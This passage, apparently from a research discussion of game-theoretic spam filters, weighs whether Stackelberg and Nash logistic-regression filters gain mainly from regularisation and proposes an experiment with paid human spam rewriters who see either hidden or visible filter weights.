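Testing on old mail may even put the Stackelberg filter at a disadvantage. In the penalised one-email game, that filter was better only because the attacker edited less in response to it. Archived spam stays the same whichever filter the researcher tests, so the results don't reflect how much a filter would reduce editing. If the archived spam resembles what the model's attacker would send, we should expect the Nash filter to do at least as well. The 16:14 record therefore shows only that the two filters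 handle the same later mail about equally well, and is no evidence that commitment is useless.

Regularisation is a simpler explanation for the lead over ordinary filters. Making a filter robust to edits discourages large weights, much as an ordinary penalty does. Brückner and Scheffer tuned the ordinary filters' penalties on mail from the training period, so those penalties may have been too weak for mail that had since changed. A heavier penalty might have given the ordinary filters much of the same benefit without a model of an attacker.

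The experiments give mixed support for the explanation that the game models mainly prevent overfitting. Their lead shrank with more training data, which fits this explanation. More mail from 2007 doesn't show how spammers will write in 2010, so a lead that came purely from predicting new spam should have lasted. But the filters for TREC 2007 also trained on only 400 messages, and there the game models gained little. If they were merely better at learning from small samples, they should have gained there too, although most scores on that collection were already above 0.95, which left little room for improvement. These results suggest that the game models provide a kind of regularisation that suits changing mail, but it remains unclear whether the attacker's incentives are essential to it.

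### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test whether the order of moves matters, researchers need attackers who respond to the filter being tested. They could recruit people to rewrite real spam and pay them for each message that gets through, minus a charge for time spent. Independent readers would check that each message still makes its original offer. Because the attackers would have real incentives and edit real words, researchers would not have to assume that a squared distance captures the burden of changing a message, or that a message can contain fractions of words.

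The experiment would compare four filters, all trained on the same messages:

1. Ordinary logistic regression, with its penalty tuned on mail from the training period.
2. Logistic regression with a heavier penalty, chosen so that its weight vector is as long as the Stackelberg filter's.
3. Nash logistic regression.
4. The Stackelberg model with logistic loss.

Researchers would estimate $\rho_A$ using data from a pilot group of attackers, then randomly assign new attackers to one of two conditions in the main experiment. In the hidden condition, attackers would know the training messages and the kind of filter but not its weights, and all four filters would be tested on the same rewritten spam. In the visible condition, each attacker would see the weights of one filter and write spam to evade it.

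Let $L_N$ and $L_S$ be the losses of the Nash and Stackelberg filters, counting both missed spam and blocked legitimate mail. The effect of letting attackers see the commitment is

$$\Delta=\big(L_N^{\text{visible}}-L_S^{\text{visible}}\big)-\big(L_N^{\text{hidden}}-L_S^{\text{hidden}}\big).$$

If one filter is simply better at handling unfamiliar mail, its advantage is about the same in both conditions and cancels out of $\Delta$. The Stackelberg model predicts a positive $\Delta$. In the penalised one-email game, for example, the Stackelberg filter was better by 0.017 when the attacker could see it and worse by 0.013 when the attacker could not, so $\Delta$ is 0.030.

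Comparing the Stackelberg filter with logistic regression under a heavier penalty shows how much the game calculation adds. Smaller weights give attackers less reason to edit, whatever the learner's reason for choosing them. The one-email game has only one weight, so a heavier penalty can produce exactly the Stackelberg filter. With thousands of words, two filters can have weight vectors of the same length and still rely on different words. If the Stackelberg filter does better than this control when attackers can see both, the game calculation provides a benefit that a heavier penalty alone does not. If they do equally well, a provider could use the simpler method and avoid estimating the attacker's costs.

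In this experiment, the attackers assigned to different filters have to be separate people who do not share what they learn. An email provider could not run it by giving each filter to half its customers, because spammers send the same template to both halves. They would adapt to the mixture, and each filter would face spam partly written against the other.
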